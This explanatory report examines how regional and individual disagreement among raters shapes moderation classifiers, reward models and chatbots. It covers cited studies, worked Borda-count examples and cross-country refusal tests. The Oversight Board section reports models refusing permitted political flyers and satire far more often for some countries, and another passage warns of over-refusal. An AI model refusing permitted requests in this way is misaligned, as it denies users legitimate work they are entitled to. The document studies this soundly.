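Picking out items for people to review was easier. The researchers trained the two open models to distinguish the 485 culturally sensitive D3CODE items from 485 that all groups considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Always answering "sensitive" would score 0.67, and only Gemma's improvement over that was statistically significant (p = 0.044). Models trained on D3CODE did not work reliably on the other two datasets.

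Half of the items in this test were sensitive, compared with about one in nine in the full dataset. A model that finds 75% of sensitive items and wrongly flags 33% of the others would have an F1 of 0.72 in the test. In the full dataset, about 22% of the items it flagged would be sensitive, twice as many as in a random selection. That could save a company money, but reviewers would still spend most of their time on items that aren't sensitive, and a quarter of the sensitive ones would never reach them.

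The models may also have learned to recognise mildly offensive comments rather than cultural disagreement. Models trained to find sensitive items could also pick out items that every group considered unsafe, without being trained to do so.

### Disagreement within countries and communities

Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018), in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, had people from 50 countries score the same social media comments for toxicity. In 18,125 ratings, they found highly significant differences between countries but more variation between individuals. They concluded that systems for scoring hate should account for the individual user. Their result fits the small zone effects well, but it does not show that the individual variation comes from considered opinions, because some people avoid the ends of a rating scale and others answer carelessly.

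Country may be too crude a measure of culture. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. Even if values completely determined how people rate content, country could explain only about a fifth of the differences in their ratings. Researchers who use countries know about this problem. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* equates culture with nationality but calls this a starting point, and Saakyan and colleagues call their division into zones reductionist.

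Asking raters about their values directly might work better. Davani and colleagues argue that moral values matter far more than geography, but their figures are less decisive. They estimate that two people in the same country would have to differ by two points on a five-point scale of concern about harm for their ratings to differ by as much as the average gap between the African-Islamic and English-speaking zones. The estimated effect of a country's average concern was about twice as large as that of an individual's, but with only 21 countries it was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Neither geography nor the values questionnaire explains most of the differences between raters.

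People may even disagree more about their own country than about others. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) examines how AI models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences. The researchers asked 200 people in Brazil, Britain, India, South Africa and the United States about situations in which the two conflict. In one, a guest at an Indian dinner wants to start eating while the food is hot, but custom is to wait for the host. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. The researchers collected 4,098 judgments on 63 situations.

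The country where a situation took place was the strongest predictor of whether people followed the local norm. Culture mattered in that sense, since people adjusted their answers to the place. But they agreed least about situations in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest this is because people know how varied their own society is and have a simpler picture of others.

The study was about etiquette, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation. If the same thing happens in moderation, a company that sends Kenyan posts to Kenyan moderators may see agreement among moderators fall even as decisions improve, because outsiders can agree with one another by relying on the same stereotype. A quality team that looked only at agreement scores would then prefer the outsiders.

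Members of a community that a slur targets can also disagree about it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some Black people, LGBTQ people and women have reclaimed. For each of three slurs, six to nine members of the targeted community judged 100 online texts. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was at most 0.33 for any question about any slur. Alpha ranged from −0.06 to 0.25 for the question of whether a moderation system should report a text as hate speech.

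The lowest value, for the n-word when raters assumed an author from outside the Black community, may not reflect much disagreement, because alpha, like kappa, can be close to zero even when nearly all the verdicts are the same. The other values are low enough to suggest real disagreement, but 21 volunteers recruited through networks for AI researchers cannot represent three large communities. The volunteers also received no policy to apply, so this was descriptive rating.

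Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Two raters interpreted a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one took it as a reference to Beyoncé. Raters' answers also often depended on whether they assumed the author belonged to the community, but they saw no profile or conversation that might have shown who was speaking.

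## What models learn from regionally uneven judgments

Regional differences between raters are usually small compared with differences between individuals, but they can matter more in training. When a company pools verdicts from hundreds of raters, individual quirks largely cancel out, but a tendency shared by most raters in a region does not.

What a model learns from this tendency depends on how the company divides the work among raters. If raters from several regions judge the same items, the model learns a blend of their norms. If each region judges only material in its own language, the model can become stricter in some languages than in others.

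### Blending: several regions judge the same items

Suppose raters in region A say that a certain kind of insult breaks the policy 20% of the time, and raters in region B say so 90% of the time. A company trains a classifier on their verdicts without telling it where each rater lives. The classifier gives each post a score q between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty for mismatches with the verdicts. If a share p of the verdicts on this kind of insult say "violates", the most common penalty, cross-entropy, averages:

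penalty = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when q = p, so training pushes the score towards the share of verdicts that say "violates". That share depends on whom the company hired:

- 80% of verdicts from A and 20% from B: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34
- 50% from each region: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

If the platform removes everything that scores above 0.5, the insult stays up in the first case and comes down in the second, even though the policy and each region's reading of it are the same in both. The outcome changes once region B supplies more than about 43% of the verdicts. A company that moves work to a cheaper contractor could therefore change the norm its model learns without anyone deciding to. With a removal threshold of 0.3, the platform would remove the insult in both cases, and with 0.7 in neither.

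A gap of 70 percentage points is unusually large. Moving from the first pool to the second changes the score by 0.3 times the gap, so a ten-point gap would change it by only 0.03. With a gap that small, hiring would affect only posts already close to the threshold.

Majority labels make the minority region's judgments harder to detect. If three randomly chosen raters judge each post, the classifier learns scores of about 0.27 and 0.57 instead of 0.34 and 0.55. With a very large number of raters per post, the scores would approach 0 and 1. The training data from the first pool would then contain no sign that nearly everyone in region B objected.

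Keeping individual verdicts avoids this, but the resulting score of 0.34 still describes neither region. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) raises the same objection to averaging experts' ratings of mental health chatbots. The experts' agreement on one quality, how well the chatbot handled boundaries, was only 0.087 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where an average that no expert would endorse could do the most damage.

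### Splitting: each region judges its own language

Splitting can happen on platforms that route posts by language, as Meta does. If region A's raters see only posts in language A and region B's see only posts in language B, the classifier will learn to score the insult at about 0.2 in one language and 0.9 in the other. It can learn this difference because the text shows a post's language but not the rater's home region. The platform would then leave the insult up in language A and remove its exact translation in language B, although its policy doesn't distinguish between the languages.

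Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the problem, because raters from the two regions never judge the same post, and raters in region B would agree with one another 82% of the time. To find the difference, the company would have to translate some posts and have raters in both regions judge them.

A classifier can also become stricter in one language even when raters in both regions apply the policy identically. If half of the training posts in language B break the rules, but only 5% of those in language A do, the classifier may learn to give higher violation scores to any post in language B.

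Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found a gap of this kind in Perspective API, a Google service that Reddit and *The New York Times* have used to score how toxic comments are. They machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher on a 0-to-1 scale, while Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations. At Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English.

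Machine translation can soften insults, so the researchers also translated Italian tweets into both German and English. The German versions again scored higher.

Strict German raters are a poor explanation for this gap, because summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German than in English. More than 10% of all the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries were one of a few exact values, which suggests a technical fault. Nogara and colleagues, who collected their scores in 2022 and 2023, could not inspect the model to find the cause. Their results show how splitting would look to users, but not that uneven ratings caused it here.

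*From One to Many* (2024) reports a smaller check with 50 plainly toxic English sentences. Average scores were higher when the sentences were translated into German and Portuguese, and 34 of the 50 scored higher in Portuguese than in English. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

### One classifier, five countries' decisions

A model can also learn different standards for blocking content in different countries, even within a single language. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on English tweets from 2011 to 2020, some of which Twitter had blocked in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. For each tweet, a classifier predicted which of the five countries, if any, Twitter had blocked it in.

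The best classifier reached an F1 of about 93 out of 100, with higher scores for France and Germany (about 95) than for India and Russia (about 86). GPT-4o, a much larger model that had not been trained on these decisions, scored only about 53. General knowledge about the five countries was evidently not enough to predict what Twitter had blocked in each.

The amount of data also mattered. The researchers had more than 36,000 blocked posts each for Germany, France and Turkey, but only about 5,000 each for India and Russia. The smallest classifier scored 78 for Germany, 0.6 for India and 0 for Russia, so it had learned almost nothing about the two countries with the least data. A company that collects few ratings from a region could have the same problem, which would barely show in an overall score.

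*A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2021) explains that Twitter usually blocked a tweet in a single country because that country's government had made a legal request. The classifiers trained on these labels therefore learned what governments wanted blocked, not how different moderators read the same policy. Yadav and colleagues found that the posts blocked in India and Turkey were mostly political, while those blocked in Germany and France were mostly hateful or otherwise harmful.

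The high scores may also overstate how well the classifiers judge individual posts. Elmas and colleagues checked in December 2020 which tweets in their collection were still blocked. Of these, 48% came from accounts that Twitter had blocked entirely, so their labels did not depend on what the individual tweet said. Almost two-thirds of the collection consisted of retweets, so copies of the same text may appear in both the training and the test data. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising a text or an account's favourite topics.

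Still, the experiment shows that one model can learn several regional norms if the training data keep them separate. If the researchers had merged the five labels into one, "blocked somewhere", the classifier would have learned to flag a post about Kashmir even in Germany because India had objected to it.

### Reward models and the Borda count

Chatbot developers often ask raters which of two answers is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score u, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

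P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all raters share the same underlying scores and disagree only because their choices are noisy. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when choices also depend on something the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to an alternative.

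Suppose a user asks a borderline question, and the chatbot can comply, hedge or refuse. Of the raters, 60% come from a region that ranks the answers comply, hedge, refuse. The other 40% come from a region that ranks them hedge, refuse, comply. The Borda counts are:

- Comply beats hedge with 60% of raters and refuse with 60%, for an average of 0.60.
- Hedge beats comply with 40% and refuse with 100%, for an average of 0.70.
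- Refuse beats comply with 40% and hedge with 0%, for an average of 0.20.

Hedging wins even though most raters would rather the chatbot complied. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which three of five people like blue best but the Borda count selects red.

The reason is that a single set of scores cannot reproduce all three comparisons. The best the reward model can do is to get each answer's total number of wins right:

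| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Comply or hedge | 60% | 42% |
| Comply or refuse | 60% | 78% |
| Hedge or refuse | 100% | 82% |

Both columns add up to 120% for "comply". But to match the totals, the model has to predict that most raters prefer hedging to complying, which is false. An answer with more predicted wins always has a higher score, so the scores follow the Borda count.

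Hiring also affects the result here, but the threshold is different: the reward model favours complying only if the first region supplies more than two-thirds of the raters. If each region rated answers only in its own language, the reward model could learn to favour complying in one language and hedging in the other.

It is debatable whether the compromise is a bad result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the Borda count favours answers to which no group strongly objects over answers that a narrow majority likes best. A company that serves both regions might want that. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a voting rule, so the company should know that it has chosen one.

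The result also depends on which answers the raters see. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends their result to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under DPO, the Borda count gives more weight to answers that appear more often in the data. In the example, hedging wins only if refusals make up more than 20% of the sampled answers. If the chatbot rarely refuses while the company collects comparisons, complying wins, even with the same raters.

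Another assumption is unlimited data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF does follow the majority when a single person labels each comparison. That is limited reassurance, because the majority for each comparison is then that one person's choice, which may differ from what most people in either region would choose.

Raters could also manipulate a Borda count. If the 60% pretended to prefer refusing over hedging, the count for hedging would fall to 0.40 and complying would win with 0.60. They would have to know how the other region votes and coordinate their answers, and a company that audits its raters might notice. Manipulation by raters therefore seems less likely than honest disagreement, but a campaign by politically motivated users who rate a chatbot's answers seems more plausible.

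Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly wealthy users. These users find information about grants for low-income students slightly annoying, so the chatbot stops providing it, which greatly harms the few who need it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. A strong objection from raters in a region where an insult has led to violence therefore counts no more than a mild preference elsewhere.

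An experiment with real data shows that a reward model trained on two standards can end up between them. Half of the comparisons in a dataset from Anthropic reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for a model trained on both.

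Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters who merely interpret their instructions differently could create the same mixture. These two sets of instructions asked for different things, so two regions' readings of one policy would presumably differ much less than they did.

### Asking about facts or about the rule

Differences in severity can come from the question asked as well as from the people answering it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested four simple, invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or texts for each rule. Twenty people per item saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Another 20 never saw the rule and only said whether certain features were present, such as a large dog. If someone reported any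 of three forbidden features, the researchers counted the answer as a violation.

Both methods should logically give the same result, but people found more violations when they answered the factual questions. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Telling the group that answered factual questions what the judgments were about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they have to accuse them of breaking a rule.

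Models trained on factual labels wrongly reported more violations than models trained on judgments of whether content broke the rule. They lost as much accuracy as if the researchers had corrupted 20% to 40% of the labels. For online comments, switching from factual labels to judgments of the rule raised accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for keeping the factual labels and using a larger model.

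The study's participants all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and it did not compare countries. Its finding matters for regional comparisons because contractors in different regions may phrase the task differently. If one contractor asks "Does this post contain a slur?" and another asks "Does this post break the slur policy?", the first contractor's answers will probably produce a stricter model, even if its raters are no stricter as people. The DICES dataset used the factual method for all raters, deriving its overall verdicts from their answers to separate questions. A model trained on those verdicts could therefore be stricter than the raters would be if asked for an overall judgment.

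The study's models are now very old, and the experiment is most useful as an early demonstration that the wording of a rating task can change what a model learns. A larger model would not correct this, because the ratings it learned from would not show that the raters would have answered a different question more leniently.

### Ratings from the United States and Germany

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained chatbots on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people: 563 in the United States, 525 in Germany and seven who did not state a country. Each person read five answers that a chatbot without safety training had given to prompts about gender, and rated each one for toxicity, stereotypes, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings. German participants read translations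 that a native speaker had checked.

People who rated the same answer differed in about 85% of cases, but country had no statistically significant effect on any of the five qualities, though helpfulness came closest (p = 0.07). This is consistent with the small effects of cultural zones in the pooled data, although two wealthy Western countries are a weak test of regional differences. Other rater characteristics did matter. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than white participants', and conservatives' odds were 27% higher than liberals'.

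The researchers then used DPO to tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They compared models tuned on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, but did not make this comparison for Americans and Germans. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those tuned on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were almost 0.05 higher for models tuned on ratings from liberals than from conservatives, and from white participants than from Black participants. Models can therefore learn a group's tendencies from its ratings, which makes it plausible that they would learn a region's too.

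Those scores came from another AI model, GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time. That level of agreement is reasonable for toxicity in general, but it can't settle disputes between groups. If Black and white participants have different ideas of what an emotionally aware answer is, a higher score may only mean that a model's answers are closer to what GPT-4o-mini rates as emotionally aware.

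How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. They tuned models on all groups' toxicity ratings in five ways and compared them with untuned models:

| Labels used for tuning | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One randomly chosen rating for each answer | −0.146 |
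| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

The first part of that conclusion is plausible, but the models being compared also had different amounts of training data. Keeping every rating produced 5,475 training labels, whereas majority voting left at most one label for each of 1,761 answers, and requiring full agreement left about 260. More data alone could explain part of the difference.

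Having only one label per answer doesn't easily explain why majority voting did worse, since averaging also leaves one label per answer and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. An average partly reflects how strongly the minority felt, but it doesn't show whether the raters were divided. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority voting than for preserving every individual view.

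Ties also weakened majority voting. With about three raters per answer and a five-point scale, all three must often have chosen different ratings. The researchers broke ties at random, so the "majority" was sometimes one person's opinion. This may be why majority voting did barely better than choosing a rating at random. Ties would be much rarer on a platform whose moderators choose only between "violates" and "allowed".

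The format of the ratings also made a difference. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, compared with 0.198 when the researchers converted the same ratings to yes or no. Like averaging, the five-point scale preserves information about how strongly people feel.

### What lower toxicity does not prove

A less toxic model does not necessarily represent its raters better. None of the comparisons tested whether women, conservatives or Germans thought the tuned models reflected their views. A model could become less toxic by adopting the strictest group's standard everywhere, which would leave everyone else worse represented than before.

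Lower toxicity also does not show that a model applies a policy correctly. A chatbot that refused every question about gender would have very low toxicity scores. The tuned models probably did not go that far, since tuning on toxicity ratings also raised their scores for emotional awareness. But Ali and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless requests, or whether they could still quote a slur to explain it. A model that simply avoids offensive words would make mistakes on posts like the Arabic one about reclaimed insults.

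Saakyan and colleagues similarly warn that if developers always side with the group that calls a culturally sensitive item unsafe, models may refuse too much or censor legitimate speech. In the earlier example, such a rule would apply region B's standard to everyone. A toxicity score would also have counted many of Meta's removals of harmless posts over the word "shaheed" as successes.

### From small models to frontier models

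The models in these experiments were far smaller than today's leading chatbots, and some of the results depend on their size. Ali and colleagues deliberately tuned models that lacked safety training. A leading chatbot starts out much less toxic, so changing how its developer combines ratings could not reduce toxicity by nearly as much as 0.24. The 53% figure is also specific to their raters and five-point scale.

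Blending does not depend on the size of the model. A larger classifier trained on the same pooled verdicts would still learn to output 0.34 or 0.55, and would probably get closer to that value than a smaller one would. The Borda result may apply better to large reward models than to small ones, because it assumes a model flexible enough to give every answer its own score.

However, larger models could be more prone to splitting. They recognize dialect, spelling and local references better, so they can often infer where a post comes from without a location label. If Kenyan raters mostly judge posts about Kenya and American raters mostly judge posts about the United States, a capable model could learn a separate norm for each country within English. The results from Yadav and colleagues point in this direction. The smallest classifier learned almost nothing about what Twitter blocked in India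 and Russia, while models with about a billion parameters learned both fairly well from the same data.

Leading developers do not rely on human ratings alone. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against written principles. Ali and colleagues criticise this approach for bypassing human disagreement. The method should reduce the influence of where raters live, but its principles are also worded generally, and how the model interprets them depends partly on its earlier training. If that training included uneven human judgments, the model could pass them on while appearing to apply one written standard.

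A developer could test this directly by training two copies of a reward model on the same answers, one with ratings from each region, and comparing the chatbots trained with them. It should also repeat the test with two separate groups of raters from one region, to see how much the chatbots differ for reasons other than region.

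## Tests of how AI systems apply one policy across languages and places

Leading chatbots treat the same request differently depending on the country it concerns, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, the Board tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States).

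Two prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify violence or joke about it. The Board named four targets in each place, such as the king or the government in general, and sent every request five times. This produced 13,524 usable responses. All the prompts were in English and came from an Australian internet address.

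The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% about the freer ones. EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026) reports refusal rates of 45% for China, 43% for Thailand, 9% for the United States and 8% for Britain. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for freer ones (confidence interval 2.8 to 27.1). The interval is wide because the comparison covers only ten places, no matter how many responses the Board collected from each model.

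The other prompts showed no such gap. For both groups of places, models refused 41% of requests for opinions and over 90% of requests involving violence.

### What could explain the gap

The Board did not identify a cause, but its results count against some simple explanations. The table shows refusal rates for flyers and limericks in eight of the ten models:

| Model | Freer places | Restrictive places |
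|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

One possible cause is the text that models learn from. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) raises the concern that models are repeating government restrictions. Taiwan's results fit this explanation. Taiwan protects free speech, yet models refused about 24% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 11% for the other four freer places. Taiwanese law wouldn't lead a model to refuse these requests, but a model might do so if it had learned from its training data that Taiwan's government is a sensitive subject. However, Google presumably trained Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro on similar data,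 and only one of them refused, so later training, in which developers teach a model what to decline, must matter too.

Chinese censorship of Chinese models can't be the main cause either, because for flyers and limericks the gap between restrictive and freer places was about as large in Google's and Meta's models as in DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-V3 did favour China's leaders in all 60 of the opinions it gave about them. *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026) also reports a study by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu that found far more refusals and distortions in four Chinese models than in five Western ones.

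Legal caution is a third possible explanation. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer about the king of Thailand and cited the country's ban on insulting the monarchy. Yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick agreed every time to write flyers against President Erdoğan, although Turkey also enforces laws against such criticism. The models' stated reasons are also poor evidence of why they refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 usually refused to write a flyer about Erdoğan and once explained that this applied to any political figure "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

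Concern for the user's safety fits more of the results. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, and handing out a flyer is riskier than writing a poem. When models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for freer governments. The flyer prompt also began by saying there was a protest in the country. The models probably did not receive the Australian address, so they may have assumed the user was in Bangkok and could go to prison.

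No prompt described a protest outside the country being criticised, which weakens the Board's warning that people in Brisbane might get less help with a protest about China. A better test would ask for a flyer against the Thai king for a protest in Brisbane, and one against King Charles for a protest in Bangkok. If refusals depended on where the protest was held, the more likely cause would be concern for safety, and if they depended on who was criticised, it would be legal caution or an association from the training data.

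For now, the most plausible explanation combines two causes, as the Board also suggests. Later training largely determines how readily a model refuses, and associations from the training data influence which countries trigger a refusal.

### Safety judged by local law and custom

The Board considers it a fault when a model's answers reflect a repressive local law. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) instead includes local law in its definition of safety. The benchmark has 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, each combining a short text with a picture. A user might ask whether to pack "this" and attach a photo of an e-cigarette. Raters from each place decide whether the model's answer encourages harm, danger or illegal acts, given local law and social conditions. Telling the user to pack it is unsafe in Singapore, which bans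 importing e-cigarettes, but unremarkable in most countries.

Raters judge cultural appropriateness separately from safety. Advice to give someone a clock, for example, is safe everywhere but inappropriate in a Chinese setting, because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral.

If a company applies one standard everywhere, and a British and a Singaporean rater reach opposite verdicts on the same answer, either one of them is wrong or the rule is unclear. In Pluralis both raters can be right, because the place is part of the question. TikTok's regional rules work similarly. One drawback of this approach is that, although Pluralis doesn't cover Thailand, a Thai rater who took its definition literally would have to call a flyer insulting the king unsafe, which is the outcome the Board objects to.

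Pluralis can't show how often countries disagree, since fewer than 1% of its prompts appear in more than one place. It also doesn't settle whose customs count as local. In Singapore, for example, the raters were Malay and Tamil speakers, with no group from the country's Chinese majority. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was above 0.9 in Singapore and Bangladesh but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. This gap may be due to the raters rather than the language, because an agency's raters judged the English prompts and nine of the researchers judged the Korean ones.

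Parrish and colleagues also used an automated judge to score three unnamed models. One gave unsafe answers to 64% of the Singaporean prompts in Tamil and 24% of those in English. Each percentage appears to come from fewer than 30 answers, and part of the gap probably reflects the model's poor Tamil. Outside Taiwan, 18% to 29% of the models' non-English answers were badly ungrammatical, compared with less than 2% of their English ones. For the models with fewer violations, the judge missed 61% to 68% of those that people found.

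### Seven moderation systems without a shared definition

If a company replaced its raters with a model, it would remove differences between raters, but the results would depend on which model it chose. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences about 125 groups through seven systems. These included moderation tools from OpenAI, Mistral and Google, and general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's tool.

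The systems also scored friendly sentences containing slurs differently. Sentences that praised Black people but used a slur for them scored at least 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at most 0.14 with OpenAI's tool. A platform's choice between these two could determine whether posts that reclaim a slur stay up.

The scores exaggerate some of the differences because the systems use different scales. OpenAI's tool flagged sentences that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above about 0.63. The researchers deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech, so the experiment is the machine equivalent of descriptive rating and can't show whether the systems would disagree about a written rule.

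### AI moderators with the same policy

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models apply 177 written rules to 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The rules came from Bluesky's published policy and from the company that supplies its automated checks. Compared with label definitions alone, detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought the models' verdicts closer to those of the human raters. Detailed guidelines had a similar effect on people in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

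Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label. Even on posts that Bluesky had labelled, where they disagreed most, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78. The researchers then asked both models which rules supported each decision. When the models agreed on the label, the rules one cited often were mostly those the other cited often (a rank correlation of 0.82). When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. For example, Gemma labelled a crude insult involving Christ as intolerance and cited its effect on Christians, while Qwen labelled it as rude because of its language.

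Some of this drop is automatic, because each label has its own rules. A model that chooses "intolerance" will cite different rules from one that chooses "rude". The citations may also be justifications that played no part in the decision, like the reasons chatbots gave the Oversight Board.

Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision in these disputes, but their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.27), so a human referee would not have settled them. Where one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two researchers agreed on the better decision in just 40% of cases. Both models had the full text of the policy, so missing guidance did not cause the disputes, which suggests that Hart's penumbra of debatable cases exists for software too.

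The models still did better than Bluesky's own system at finding violations. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system. But the researchers had found only about 27 violations among these posts, and they judged nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged to be acceptable. They relied on their own reading of the policy and did not use professional moderators.

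### The same rule alone and among 57

A model can also apply the same rule differently depending on which other rules accompany it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this with 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Six judge models, which developers use to grade other models' answers, assessed 500 conversations against each rule alone and against all the rules at once.

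In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but flagged none when it was given all 57 rules.

The researchers scored a violation as 1, an unsure verdict as ½ and no violation as 0. Since breaking any rule breaks the set, a consistent judge should satisfy:

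verdict on the set = the highest verdict on any single rule

With two rules, the judges failed this test in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, compared with 40% to 80% with all 57. Stray errors could produce much of that increase. If a judge checking each rule separately had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, and these errors were independent, it would report at least one violation in 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or about 44%, of harmless conversations. It would then appear inconsistent even if its verdict on the full set were always correct.

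Comparing verdicts on one rule at a time avoids this problem, but the judges still changed their verdicts. Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted by a statistically significant amount on 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always towards leniency in the full set. The largest shifts tended to involve style, such as being concise, but some affected rules that OpenAI ranks as most important, including one about staying within an agreed scope of action.

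Leniency can be reasonable, because one rule in a policy can limit another, as when a rule about being thorough limits a rule about being concise. Courts also read a law as a whole. But developers who train models on written principles often check one principle at a time, so they may train the model to a stricter standard than the whole document sets.

Liao and colleagues made the verdicts more consistent by rewriting the rules to state which take priority and which exceptions apply. Two rewritten versions made the verdicts consistent for 18% and 21% of conversations, and inconsistent for 4%. Training one judge to match its full-set verdicts to its separate ones cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. They note that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid, so consistency isn't evidence of which reading the company intended.

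The study compared each judge only with itself and did not test regional rules. But if platform policies have the same effect, a company that adds a long list of national exceptions could make its AI moderator more lenient about rules the company did not mean to change.

### Wording and purpose

Models that disagree about hard cases may still understand the purpose of rules. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested this in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* using everyday rules, including Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. Another rule banned dogs from a restaurant to prevent noisy disturbances. A well-trained guide dog violates only the wording of that rule, while a naughty pet monkey violates only its purpose.

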